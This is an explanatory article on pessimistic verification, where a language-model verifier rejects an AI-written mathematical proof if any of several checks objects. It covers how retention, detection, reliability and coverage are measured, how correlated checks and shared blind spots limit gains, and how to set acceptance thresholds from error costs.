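# Pessimistic verification of AI-written proofs: gaining reliability by rejecting on any credible objection

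## What is pessimistic verification, and how are its gains and costs measured?

Pessimistic verification is a way of checking AI-written mathematical proofs. A language model looks for errors in the same proof several times, or works through it piece by piece, and the proof passes only if the model reports no errors in any of these checks. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) proposed the method under this name in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* and compared several versions of it. Developers of proof-writing systems had already been running parallel checks on each proof and giving special weight to negative verdicts. Pessimistic verification is meant to let fewer wrong proofs through, but it also rejects some correct ones, and every check takes computing time.

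### Why someone has to read the proof

Many mathematics problems have a number or formula as their answer, which a short program can check against an answer key. Developers have relied on such problems to train reasoning models, which are language models that learn to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Proof problems have no such key because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have almost no sentences in common, so a grader has to read each new proof to judge it.

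Even when an answer key exists, matching it is necessary but not sufficient for a right solution, because models can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, as Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hard2Verify*. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, measured this gap between answers and reasoning on graduate-level science questions. Their system rewrote answers as chains of justified steps and accepted 105 of these chains, of which 92 ended in the answer on the key. A separate language model, which read the chains without seeing the key, rejected the argument in 25 of those 92. No human checked these rejections, so some may be mistakes.

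One wrong step can invalidate a whole proof. Hard2Verify contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent competition problems. Mathematicians marked each of the 1,860 steps as right or wrong, counting a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier one. They found 58% of the steps right, but only 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong step. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, but a single error can still invalidate a long argument. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on unsolved mathematical problems and withdrew three of them within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

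Checking a proof carefully takes a person a long time. The mathematicians who graded competition solutions for Hard2Verify took 90 minutes on average for each one, and a review took another 63. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but models write most of their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Developers therefore use language models to check these proofs as well as write them.

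### The rule

A candidate proof is a proof by a model whose correctness nobody has settled yet. A verifier is whatever judges it: a model, a program or a longer procedure. The simplest verifier is a single request to a language model to look for errors in the whole proof, which Huang and colleagues call standard verification. Pessimistic verification makes *n* checks. Write *v* = 1 for a check that finds no error and *v* = 0 for a check that finds one. The verifier accepts the proof only if

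*v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₙ = 1.

If any check returns zero, the product is zero, whereas in a majority vote the other checks could outvote that one. The same rule applies whether each check covers the whole proof or only part of it.

A working system also has to define what counts as an objection. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system with which NVIDIA reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Two versions of the company's Nemotron model each judge a candidate proof eight times. Each judgment gives 0 for fatal errors, 0.5 for a generally correct proof with minor errors or omissions, and 1 for a complete and correct proof. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments give a readable score of 1. A small omission therefore blocks a proof, as does a judgment that breaks off without a score. Moshkov and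 colleagues state that "accepted" means only that the proof passed this test, so an accepted proof can still be wrong.

A solver usually writes several candidate proofs for each problem, and the verifier judges each one. If one passes, the system returns it. If none passes, the system can abstain, or return no solution, which makes sense for a user who would rather have nothing than a wrong proof. An olympiad gives partial credit, so when NVIDIA's system had no accepted proof, it returned its highest-ranked candidate instead of abstaining. On 30 practice problems, it accepted proofs for 25, and the candidates it returned for the other five earned 21 of a possible 35 points from a jury of three other AI models.

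An abstention is also weak evidence that the candidates were wrong. Gupta and colleagues ran 100 questions through their system to find out why it abstained. Twelve runs crashed. Of the 88 that finished, 52 failed while the system was restating the answer as a chain of steps, so no argument reached a judge.

### From four counts to five measures

Every candidate proof is either correct or wrong, and the verifier either accepts or rejects it. As a made-up example, suppose a solver writes one candidate proof for each of 100 problems, and 40 of them are correct.

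| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs | 24 | 16 (false rejections) | 40 |
| Wrong proofs | 3 (false acceptances) | 57 | 60 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

Five measures follow from these counts:

- Retention rate = correct proofs accepted ÷ all correct proofs = 24/40 = 60%. Most papers call it the true positive rate, or TPR.
- Detection rate = wrong proofs rejected ÷ all wrong proofs = 57/60 = 95%. Most papers call it the true negative rate, or TNR.
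- Reliability = correct proofs accepted ÷ all proofs accepted = 24/27 = 89%. This is precision when "correct" is the positive class.
- Coverage = problems with an accepted proof ÷ all problems = 27/100 = 27%.
- Balanced F1 = 2 × retention × detection ÷ (retention + detection) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.95 ÷ 1.55 = 74%. This is the harmonic mean of the two rates, which falls sharply if either of them is low.

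Without the verifier, the user would receive 100 proofs, of which 40% are correct. With it, the user receives 27, of which 89% are correct, but the verifier also rejects 16 correct proofs.

Retention and detection describe how the verifier treats each kind of proof. Reliability, the figure a user cares about most, depends on the solver as well. If *p* is the share of candidates that are correct, *R* the retention rate and *D* the detection rate, then

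reliability = *pR* ÷ (*pR* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *D*)).

If the same verifier checks 1,000 candidate proofs for much harder problems, and only 40 are correct, then at the same two rates it accepts 24 correct proofs and 48 wrong ones. Its reliability drops from 89% to 33%. Reliability measured on easy problems therefore does not carry over to hard ones, even if the verifier's two rates are the same on both.

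Coverage counts problems, while the other measures count proofs. This makes no difference in the table, where each problem has one candidate. With several candidates per problem, a false rejection may not harm the user, since another correct candidate may pass. But each extra wrong candidate adds another chance of a false acceptance.

### Why retention alone says little

A verifier that accepts every proof has a retention rate of 100% and a detection rate of zero. Its reliability equals the share of proofs that are correct, which is 40% in the example. Its ordinary F1 score, the harmonic mean of reliability and retention, is still 57%, but its balanced F1 is zero.

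Some real verifiers come close to accepting everything. Pandit and colleagues asked 29 models to judge the Hard2Verify solutions. GPT-4.1, an older model without long reasoning, retained 98% of the correct solutions but detected only 20% of the wrong ones. Those rates amount to accepting 41 correct solutions and 126 wrong ones, a reliability of 25%, compared with 21% for accepting all 200. GPT-5 retained fewer correct solutions, 86%, but detected 94% of the wrong ones. That amounts to accepting 36 correct solutions and 10 wrong ones, a reliability of 78%. Ranking by retention would have put GPT-4.1 ahead of GPT-5. Among the models that Pandit and colleagues prompted as critics, weak verifiers tended to fail by marking nearly everything correct.

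Balanced F1 is low for such a verifier, but a low score doesn't show which way a verifier errs. GPT-4.1 scored 34%, and NVIDIA's panel of 16 judgments gets 31% by the same formula for the opposite reason. On 300 candidates that Moshkov and colleagues audited, the panel accepted only 1.1% of the wrong proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Of the 25 proofs it accepted, 23 were correct, a reliability of 92%. The audit counted a proof as correct if the AI jury gave it full marks, and it deliberately included many difficult cases, so these rates don't describe everyday use.

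Whether a false acceptance or a false rejection does more harm depends on what happens after verification. In NVIDIA's search, a false acceptance ends work on the problem with an invalid proof. A false rejection usually only delays the search, because the rejected proof stays in the pool for revision and can still serve as the fallback. Moshkov and colleagues therefore tolerate so many false rejections. A user who gets one candidate per problem and no second round would lose a valid proof with each false rejection.

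### Counting the cost of the checks

Verification also takes computation, which researchers usually measure in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Written tokens cost more than read ones, so Huang and colleagues weight the two by price. For GPT-5-mini, they count eight input tokens as one output token. They say that systems that check every candidate 64 times independently can need thousands of model calls for a single olympiad problem.

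A fair test compares checking with other methods that use the same number of tokens. Gupta and colleagues' system wrote about 45,000 tokens per question, roughly as many as eight plain attempts would take. They therefore also ran eight plain attempts per question and returned an answer only when enough of them agreed. With each method answering 35% of the questions, the checked answers matched the key in 87.6% of cases and the agreed answers in 82.9%. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 8 points in favour of agreement to 18 points in favour of checking, so the result doesn't settle which method is more accurate. The comparison also covers only final answers. Agreement is harder to define for proofs, which may have no short answer to compare.

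### The same words for different things

Papers in this field use some terms in conflicting ways, often because they differ on which class is "positive". Huang and colleagues treat a correct proof as the positive case, so their false negative is a correct proof that the verifier rejects. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, calls that same mistake a "false positive" and uses "false negative" for accepting a flawed proof. The terms "false rejection" and "false acceptance" avoid this ambiguity.

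Precision and recall also depend on which class is called positive. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, accept a proof only if every run accepts it, and they treat "contains an error" as the positive class. For whole proofs, their recall is the detection rate, and their precision is the share of rejected proofs that are wrong. In the invented table, precision is 89% and recall 60% if "correct" is the positive class, compared with 78% (57/73) and 95% if "contains an error" is.

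Barkallah and colleagues write that recall tends to rise and precision to fall as they add runs. Precision here is the share of rejections that are deserved, so a drop in it does not mean that accepted proofs are less trustworthy. Many of their figures also count single steps or single errors instead of whole proofs, and those figures cannot be converted into retention and detection rates.

Balanced F1 is the same whichever class is treated as positive, since exchanging the classes only swaps the two rates in the formula. Its name has also caused confusion. The same quantity was called simply the F1 score in an earlier benchmark, ProcessBench, so Pandit and colleagues added the word "balanced".

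"Coverage" has at least four meanings. Gupta and colleagues divide accepted answers by attempts, where an attempt is one question in one run. Their 35% is 105 acceptances in 300 attempts, although 47 of the 100 questions had an accepted answer in at least one of the three runs. They also judge correctness by the answer key, so their precision measures the reliability of answers and doesn't directly measure the reliability of proofs. For Barkallah and colleagues, coverage is the share of flawed proofs in which the verifier flagged every known error. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) use the word for the share of problems that at least one of a model's attempts solves, even if no one can tell which attempt it was. On a set of software-repair tasks, that share rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Software tests can identify the working attempt, but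 for proofs in prose, a system gets the full benefit of extra attempts only if its verifier accepts a correct proof whenever there is one and never accepts a wrong one instead.

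## Why should one objection outweigh a majority?

A majority vote gives approvals and objections equal weight, which is reasonable if a verifier rejects correct proofs about as often as it accepts wrong ones. But most language models used as verifiers have seldom objected to correct work and have often overlooked errors. Their objections are therefore strong evidence that a proof is wrong, while their approvals are only weak evidence that it is correct.

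### How much a single verdict is worth

A single check with retention rate *R* and detection rate *D* is *R* ÷ (1 − *D*) times as likely to approve a correct proof as a wrong one, and *D* ÷ (1 − *R*) times as likely to object to a wrong proof as to a correct one.

If a verifier approves 96% of correct proofs and rejects 25% of wrong ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 0.96 ÷ 0.75 = 1.28. An objection divides those odds by 0.25 ÷ 0.04 = 6.25. If the checks err independently, seven approvals multiply the odds by about 5.6, which does not quite cancel one objection. A majority vote would pass the proof seven to one, even though the eight verdicts together make it slightly less likely to be correct.

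Checks by the same model are rarely independent. If the model misses an error for the same reason each time, a second approval adds almost nothing to the first, so approvals are even weaker evidence than this arithmetic suggests.

An objection also carries more logical weight than an approval, because one correct objection shows that the proof is flawed, while an approval means only that one check found no error. Huang and colleagues expect unfounded objections to be rare because, they say, current models usually give sound reasons before pointing to an error. This is more true of strong models than of weak ones, which make many unfounded objections.

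### Fourteen judges and a minority veto

The rates in the example come from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), in which 14 models wrote comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged whether each comment was valid. For the comments from six of the models, the researchers checked these verdicts against labels from human experts. Retention was typically above 96% and detection below 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest detection rate, 53.5%, but also the lowest retention rate, 83.8%.

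A majority vote of all 14 judges detected only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues then tried a minority veto, which rejected a comment if at least four judges called it invalid. The veto raised detection to 30.9%, with retention at 95.5%.

The veto was better than the majority, but it still accepted more than two thirds of the invalid comments. It also rejected more valid comments than invalid ones, because only about 7.5% of the labelled comments were invalid. At these rates, it would reject about 23 invalid comments and 42 valid ones in every 1,000.

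Jain and colleagues needed labelled data to choose the threshold of four. They wanted to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid, so they picked the threshold that minimized the largest error in those estimates. Someone who wants to keep bad comments away from students might choose a different threshold.

The veto handled missing verdicts well. About 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were absent or unreadable, and under this rule a missing verdict cannot count as an objection. The majority vote's largest error was 14.8 percentage points before the researchers repaired the data and 4.8 points afterwards. The repairs hardly affected the veto, whose largest error was 2.8 points.

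### What separates strong verifiers from weak ones

Much of the evidence on proofs comes from two collections of model-written solutions graded by humans. For one of them, Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten recent competitions. The models made the errors in its 200 solutions themselves. The data company Turing supplied 52 graders, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They had the official solutions, and three rounds of review followed the first marking.

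Even this procedure missed some errors. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, rechecked the labels and changed five of the 42 solutions labeled correct to incorrect. One of the five relied on the false claim that every cut dividing a rectangle into smaller ones must run all the way across it.

The other collection is IMO-GradingBench, which Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. It holds 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems, written by internal Google DeepMind models. Human experts graded each solution from 0 to 7. Luong and colleagues sorted the grades into four categories, "correct", "almost", "partial" and "incorrect", each with roughly a quarter of the solutions. A model taking the test must choose the category from the problem and solution alone. Of the five models they tried, OpenAI's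 o3 did best, choosing the right category in 54% of cases.

Huang and colleagues turned this into an accept-or-reject test and counted only solutions with the full 7 points as correct. A solution with one small flaw therefore counts as wrong, which favours a verifier that objects to small flaws.

On both collections, strong and weak verifiers differ mainly in how many errors they find. Pandit and colleagues prompted 23 language models to judge every step in Hard2Verify. All of them accepted between 84% and 98% of the correct steps, but the share of incorrect steps they caught ranged from 10% for Llama 3.3 70B to 79% for GPT-5. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in verdicts on whole proofs.

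The errors that verifiers miss are often gaps in an argument. In one Hard2Verify solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. The human graders caught this, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B marked the step correct.

### What voting does to a rare objection

Suppose each check has a 30% chance of finding the error in a wrong proof. A majority of five independent checks finds it only 16% of the time. A larger panel does worse, because adding votes makes the majority more likely to match the model's most common verdict, which in this case is wrong. If a single objection is enough to reject the proof, the same five checks catch the error 83% of the time.

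Huang and colleagues compared pessimistic verification with majority voting on 300 solutions from IMO-GradingBench. As they added checks, pessimistic verification improved steadily, while the performance of majority voting hardly changed. They left majority voting out of their later experiments, so this preliminary test is their only direct comparison.

Pandit and colleagues had already found that taking a majority vote over 4 to 16 outputs from a small model, gpt-oss-20B, at low reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve its marking of steps. Letting the model reason for longer raised its balanced F1 from 60% to 71%. They suggest that time to think about each step helps more than several rushed judgments. But the voting rule may also explain why voting helped so little, since they combined the outputs only by majority.

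*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, by Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), gives a more mixed picture of voting. They asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs that a weaker model had written for two hard olympiad problems. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Taking a majority vote over five judgments did not solve the problem, nor did showing GPT-5 a correct solution. Elsewhere in the study, they noticed that at least one of several judgments often finds the mistake.

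They also found that when a system has to choose the best of several proofs, averaging more judgments per proof improved the choice, up to about 32 judgments. This fits the asymmetry, because an error that one check in three detects will not change a majority vote but will lower the proof's average score, which may be enough to rank it below a correct proof. Averaging can therefore help to choose between proofs even when a majority vote is a poor way to decide whether to accept one.

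Another option is to compare the content of the judgments. Mahdavi and colleagues showed a model several judgments of the same proof and asked it to pick the best one, so that a single convincing objection could decide the verdict. On 204 competition proofs, this raised the reliability of GPT-OSS-120B from 46% to 54% but lowered its retention rate from 99% to 91%.

Lone objections are common in working systems. *SWE-Proof* (2026) uses three votes to decide whether to accept a formal specification written by a model, and the majority overrode a dissenter on about one specification in six. This rate does not show how often the dissenter was right.

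*Viva La Vida* (2026) reports that in three of twelve rounds of work on an open problem, a Gemini-based verifier approved an attempted solution that a GPT-based verifier rejected. With Gemini as the only verifier, the system would have announced three times that it had solved the problem. This supports using different models, but it is weaker support for a veto, because any rule requiring more than one approval would have stopped the announcements.

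### When an objection deserves less weight

A verifier that objected to 30% of all proofs at random would detect 30% of wrong proofs and reject 30% of correct ones. Its objections would multiply the odds that a proof is wrong by exactly 1, leaving them unchanged. Under a veto, five such checks would reject 83% of the wrong proofs and 83% of the correct ones. The accepted proofs would be no more reliable than before, despite the high detection rate.

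Real verifiers lie between this extreme and the lopsided judges in the study of programming feedback. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge computer programs and used a full set of tests to determine which programs worked. About 20% of the programs were faulty, but the judges' rejection rates ranged from 10.5% to 52.6%. The strictest judge must therefore have rejected many working programs.

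The table below applies the earlier arithmetic to verifiers from several studies. The last column shows how many approvals one objection cancels if the checks err independently. Both rates for the judges in Shu's panel follow from their rejection rate and accuracy, and the detection rate for GPT-5-mini follows from its retention rate and balanced F1.

| Verifier and task | Retention | Detection | Approvals cancelled by one objection |
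|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge of programming feedback (Jain and colleagues) | 96% | 25% | 7 |
| GLM-5-Turbo on programs (Shu) | 98% | 44% | 5 |
| GPT-5-mini on IMO-GradingBench (Huang and colleagues) | 92% | 66% | 2 |
| GPT-5 on Hard2Verify, whole solutions (Pandit and colleagues) | 86% | 94% | 0.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 on programs (Shu) | 54% | 78% | 0.6 |

For the last two verifiers, an approval is stronger evidence than an objection. Doubao-Seed-1.6 objects too often. GPT-5's verdicts already include a veto, because Pandit and colleagues counted a solution as rejected if GPT-5 marked any step wrong. On single steps, GPT-5 shows the usual asymmetry, with 94% retention and 79% detection. A veto reduces the asymmetry that justifies it, so the case for adding a second one is weaker.

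If one objection cancels two approvals, as the figures for GPT-5-mini suggest, that ratio alone does not justify letting one objection outweigh fifteen approvals. A strict veto needs a further reason. The fifteen approving reviews may all have missed the same kind of error, or accepting a flawed proof may harm the user far more than rejecting a correct one.

Nie and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which rejecting a correct solution is worse than accepting a wrong one, because correct solutions to a research problem are rare and human experts will review whatever the filter passes. They therefore set a limit on false rejections and looked for the rule that rejects the most wrong solutions within it. They used Hard2Verify, Putnam100 (108 solutions to problems from the Putnam university competition) and FirstProof-Eval (94 solutions to research-level problems). The next table gives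 the detection rates for 16 verdicts by GPT-5-mini, with a 10% limit on false rejections.

| Rule | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if any verdict objects | over the limit | 82.9% | over the limit |
| Reject above the best threshold | 75.4% | 82.9% | 49.2% |
| Reject only if all 16 object | 34.6% | 50.9% | 32.3% |

The veto matched the best threshold on Hard2Verify but rejected too many correct solutions in the other two collections. The comparison makes the middle row look better than it should, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same solutions they tested it on. In a fairer trial with gpt-oss-120b, they set the threshold using 100 other correct Putnam solutions. The resulting rule rejected a solution only if at least 15 of 16 verdicts were negative, which is nearly the opposite of a veto. It rejected only 17 of 58 wrong solutions,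 along with one of 50 correct ones.

One possible reason is that the correct solutions in Putnam100 are official ones, while models wrote the wrong ones. Official solutions may leave out routine steps, and a model might object to that.

Majority votes also work poorly when verifiers reject too much. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) covers four tasks in which the verifiers accepted, on average, less than a third of the good layouts. A plain majority ranked last or second to last on these tasks, and methods that weighted the verifiers differently did better. A veto would have rejected even more good layouts than the majority did.

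Nie and colleagues point out that changing the threshold only trades one kind of mistake for the other. More votes did not help much either. With gpt-oss-120b and a 5% limit on false rejections, detection on Putnam100 stayed at about 40% when the number of verdicts rose from 16 to 64. Checking the objections themselves worked better. Their system uses one set of requests to find possible errors, then checks 16 times whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. At the same 5% limit, this raised gpt-oss-120b's detection rate on FirstProof-Eval from 36% to 58%. A single objection can still defeat a proof, but only if enough of the follow-up checks confirm it.

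## How much reliability does each extra check buy?

If checks erred independently, a few of them would make an accepted proof almost certain to be correct. But repeated checks by language models tend to make the same mistakes, so extra checks add less reliability than independent ones would. If some wrong proofs pass every check, adding checks can even make the accepted proofs less reliable.

### The arithmetic of independent checks

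Let *p* be the share of candidate proofs that are correct, *a* the chance that a correct proof passes one check (the retention rate), and *b* the chance that a wrong proof passes it (one minus the detection rate). Suppose the checks are independent within each group, so that among correct proofs, and likewise among wrong ones, passing one check does not change the chance of passing the next.

A correct proof then passes all *n* checks with probability *a*ⁿ, and a wrong proof with probability *b*ⁿ. Of all candidates, a share *p* × *a*ⁿ are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*) × *b*ⁿ are wrong and accepted. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an accepted proof is correct:

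odds = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (*a* ÷ *b*)ⁿ.

Reliability is odds ÷ (1 + odds). Each further check multiplies the odds by the same factor, *a* ÷ *b*.

A single check by GPT-5-mini can serve as an example. Huang and colleagues report a retention rate of 91.7% and a balanced F1 of 76.8%, which together give the detection rate:

*D* = *F* × *R* ÷ (2*R* − *F*) = 0.768 × 0.917 ÷ (1.834 − 0.768) = 0.661.

So *a* is 0.917, *b* is about 0.339, and each check multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Take 1,000 candidate proofs, of which 300 are correct. One check accepts 275 correct proofs and 238 wrong ones, a reliability of 54%. Three independent checks would accept 231 correct proofs and 27 wrong ones, a reliability of 89%, but they would reject 69 of the 300 correct proofs, compared with 25 for one check.

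If the checks were independent, harder problems would also require only a few more of them. Pushing reliability above 90% would take four checks when 300 of 1,000 proofs are correct, and six when only 40 are.

A system can use less computation than *n* suggests by running the checks one after another and stopping at the first objection. With a limit of five checks, a wrong proof would go through 1.5 on average and a correct proof through 4.2, so most of the computation goes to correct proofs. However, running the checks in sequence takes longer than running them in parallel.

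### How real checks compare

Huang and colleagues' progressive method checks the whole proof, then smaller and smaller parts. With GPT-5-mini, it retained 85.0% of correct proofs and detected 81.6% of wrong ones. At those rates, it would accept 255 correct proofs and 129 wrong ones from the same 1,000 candidates, a reliability of 66%. Two independent standard checks would retain about as many correct proofs (252) but accept only 81 wrong ones. This comparison doesn't directly test independence, because the progressive checks differ in kind from the standard one.

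A better test is to repeat the same check. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini's standard check twelve times on each proof and rejected the proof if any run objected. Balanced F1 rose from 78% with one check to 87% with twelve. If the runs were independent and each accepted 91.7% of correct proofs, only 35% would pass all twelve, and balanced F1 could not exceed 52%. To reach 87%, at least 77% of correct proofs must pass all twelve.

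Huang and colleagues do not name the collection of proofs behind this measurement, so a single check's retention rate may have been somewhat different there. It would have had to be about 98% for twelve independent checks to keep that many correct proofs. More likely, GPT-5-mini approves many of the same correct proofs each time. This helps retention, but the model may approve some wrong proofs just as consistently. The twelve checks cost 7.1 cents per proof, compared with 0.6 cents for one.

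### Wrong proofs that always pass

A shared blind spot is an error that repeated checks all miss for the same reason. To see how much it matters, assume that 10% of the wrong proofs contain an error that GPT-5-mini never notices. The 10% is an illustration and not a measurement. For a single check to accept 33.9% of all wrong proofs as before, the other 90% must pass each check with a probability of 26.6%. After *n* checks, the number of wrong proofs accepted is

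700 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.266ⁿ).

The next table compares this case with fully independent checks. Correct proofs fail independently in both.

| Checks | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted, independent | Reliability, independent | Wrong proofs accepted, 10% blind spot | Reliability, 10% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 275 | 238 | 53.7% | 238 | 53.7% |
| 2 | 252 | 81 | 75.8% | 115 | 68.8% |
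| 3 | 231 | 27 | 89.4% | 82 | 73.9% |
| 4 | 212 | 9 | 95.8% | 73 | 74.4% |
| 5 | 195 | 3 | 98.4% | 71 | 73.3% |
| 10 | 126 | 0 | 99.99% | 70 | 64.3% |

With the blind spot, reliability peaks at four checks. By then, nearly all the wrong proofs that GPT-5-mini can catch have been rejected, and 70 remain that it will never catch. Each further check still rejects 8.3% of the surviving correct proofs. Another check improves reliability only if the surviving correct proofs are more likely to pass it than the surviving wrong ones. At the fifth check, 92% of the surviving correct proofs pass, compared with 97% of the surviving wrong ones.

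The fall after the peak assumes that each new check rejects correct proofs independently of the earlier checks. If no correct proof were rejected, reliability would rise towards a ceiling of 300 ÷ 370, or 81%. The experiment with twelve repeats suggests that GPT-5-mini loses correct proofs much more slowly than it would if its checks were independent. If it kept at least 77% of them after twelve checks, reliability with the same blind spot would be between 77% and 81%. A plateau is therefore more plausible for this model than a steep decline.

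Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, treats the general case, in which each wrong answer has its own chance of passing a check. The first checks remove the errors that are easy to catch, so later checks face harder ones. In one of Han's examples, half the answers are correct, the verifier never rejects a correct one, and a wrong one passes a check 30% of the time on average. With a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer, five checks give a reliability of 95.3%. Assuming independence would give 99.8%, understating the failure rate by a factor of 20.

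Han then allows some correct answers to pass more easily than others. As checks are added, reliability keeps rising, levels off or eventually falls, depending on how many correct and how many wrong answers pass almost every time. For a verifier that accepts 67% of correct answers per check, reliability peaks at 78.7% after five checks and drops to 62% after twenty. Han has tested the theory only on simulated data.

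A developer can estimate the correlation between verdicts by running the verifier twice on each wrong answer in a sample and counting how often both verdicts approve. The sample comes from the solver that the verifier will face, since other errors may be easier to catch. Finding a blind spot, meaning wrong answers that the verifier always accepts, takes many more verdicts per answer. Han simulated one verifier that always accepted 10% of the wrong answers and another that accepted the same 10% with a probability of 97% on each check. Repeated checks by the second verifier would eventually reject those answers, while the first would never reject them. The two verifiers looked nearly the same with five verdicts per answer, but the difference became visible with 50.

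*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) points out that rerunning the same verifier with new random seeds doesn't remove its blind spots. The wording of each review changes, but a systematic misunderstanding can persist through all of them.

### How often model judges err together

The four recent experiments below measure this dependence, though none uses proofs. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) repeatedly asked the same judge which of two responses was better. On one difficult set of pairs, the correlation between errors was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. For the smallest Qwen3 model, a majority of five verdicts was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single verdict.

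The running example shows what such figures would mean for a veto. If the correlation between two checks is *ρ*, a wrong proof passes both with probability

*b*² + *ρ* × *b* × (1 − *b*).

With GPT-5-mini's rates and the lowest of these correlations, 0.66, two checks would both miss 26% of wrong proofs, compared with 12% if the checks were independent. The second check would catch only 22% of the wrong proofs that the first let through, instead of 66%. If the checks were equally correlated on correct proofs, reliability after two checks would be 59% instead of 76%.

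Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The majority answer of 100 people served as the truth. Kohli summarized the dependence with a standard formula from survey statistics: *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* carry as much information as

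*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

Kohli's figures for unanimous verdicts are the most relevant to pessimistic verification. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. People disagreed moderately or strongly on two thirds of the items, so some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous questions. Proofs are less open to interpretation, so the gap might be smaller for them.

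Stronger models are not necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges on 400 pairs of responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges by Kohli's formula. The errors of six large models (these three and three Gemini models) had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of five small open-weight models. Adding the small models to the large ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8.

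This is not a reason to add weak models to a strict panel. The small models were right only about two thirds of the time, and under a veto each mistaken objection would cause a correct proof to be rejected. Even by majority vote, the mixed panel was slightly less accurate (91.5%) than GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%). Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a vote will be.

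Judges of mathematical answers show similar dependence. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed published verdicts from eight language models on 11,015 wrong answers to competition problems. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models.

The audit of NVIDIA's olympiad system included 177 wrong proofs. One version of the company's model gave eight of them perfect scores in all eight of its judgments. A second version, also judging eight times, rejected six of those eight, which reduced the false-acceptance rate from 4.5% to 1.1%. Moshkov and colleagues also tried a different version in place of the second, and it rejected only two of the eight. The choice of the second verifier may therefore matter a great deal, although eight proofs are too few to say how much.

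### Setting the bar by the cost of each mistake

How reliable an accepted proof must be depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Suppose that, given all the verdicts, a proof is correct with probability *q*. A false acceptance costs *A* and a false rejection costs *B*. Accepting the proof has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *A*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *q* × *B*. Accepting is cheaper if

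*q* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*).

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses payoffs that lead to the same rule. The system gains 1 for returning a correct solution, loses *C* for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining, so it should return a solution only if *q* is above *C* ÷ (1 + *C*). If a wrong proof does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 80%.

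In the running example, two independent checks (76% reliability) would not meet that threshold, but three (89%) would. With the 10% blind spot, reliability never rises above 74%, which is below the threshold, so the system should return nothing even when every check approves. If a wrong proof does 99 times as much harm, the threshold is 99%. Reaching it takes six independent checks, which together accept 59% of the correct proofs.

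This is a version of the reject option in statistics, which C. K. Chow studied in 1957 and 1970 for machines that read printed characters. Under Chow's rule, the machine names the most probable character if its probability is above a threshold and otherwise declines to answer. The threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a refusal. No other rule makes fewer errors for the same share of refusals. The rule assumes that the probabilities are known, but a proof-checking system has to estimate *q* from its record on proofs with known labels.

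Developers who do not know the costs in advance can plot a risk–coverage curve, where risk is one minus reliability. With one candidate for each of the 1,000 problems, independent checks would trace this curve:

- One check: 51% coverage, 46% risk.
- Three checks: 26% coverage, 11% risk.
- Five checks: 20% coverage, 2% risk.

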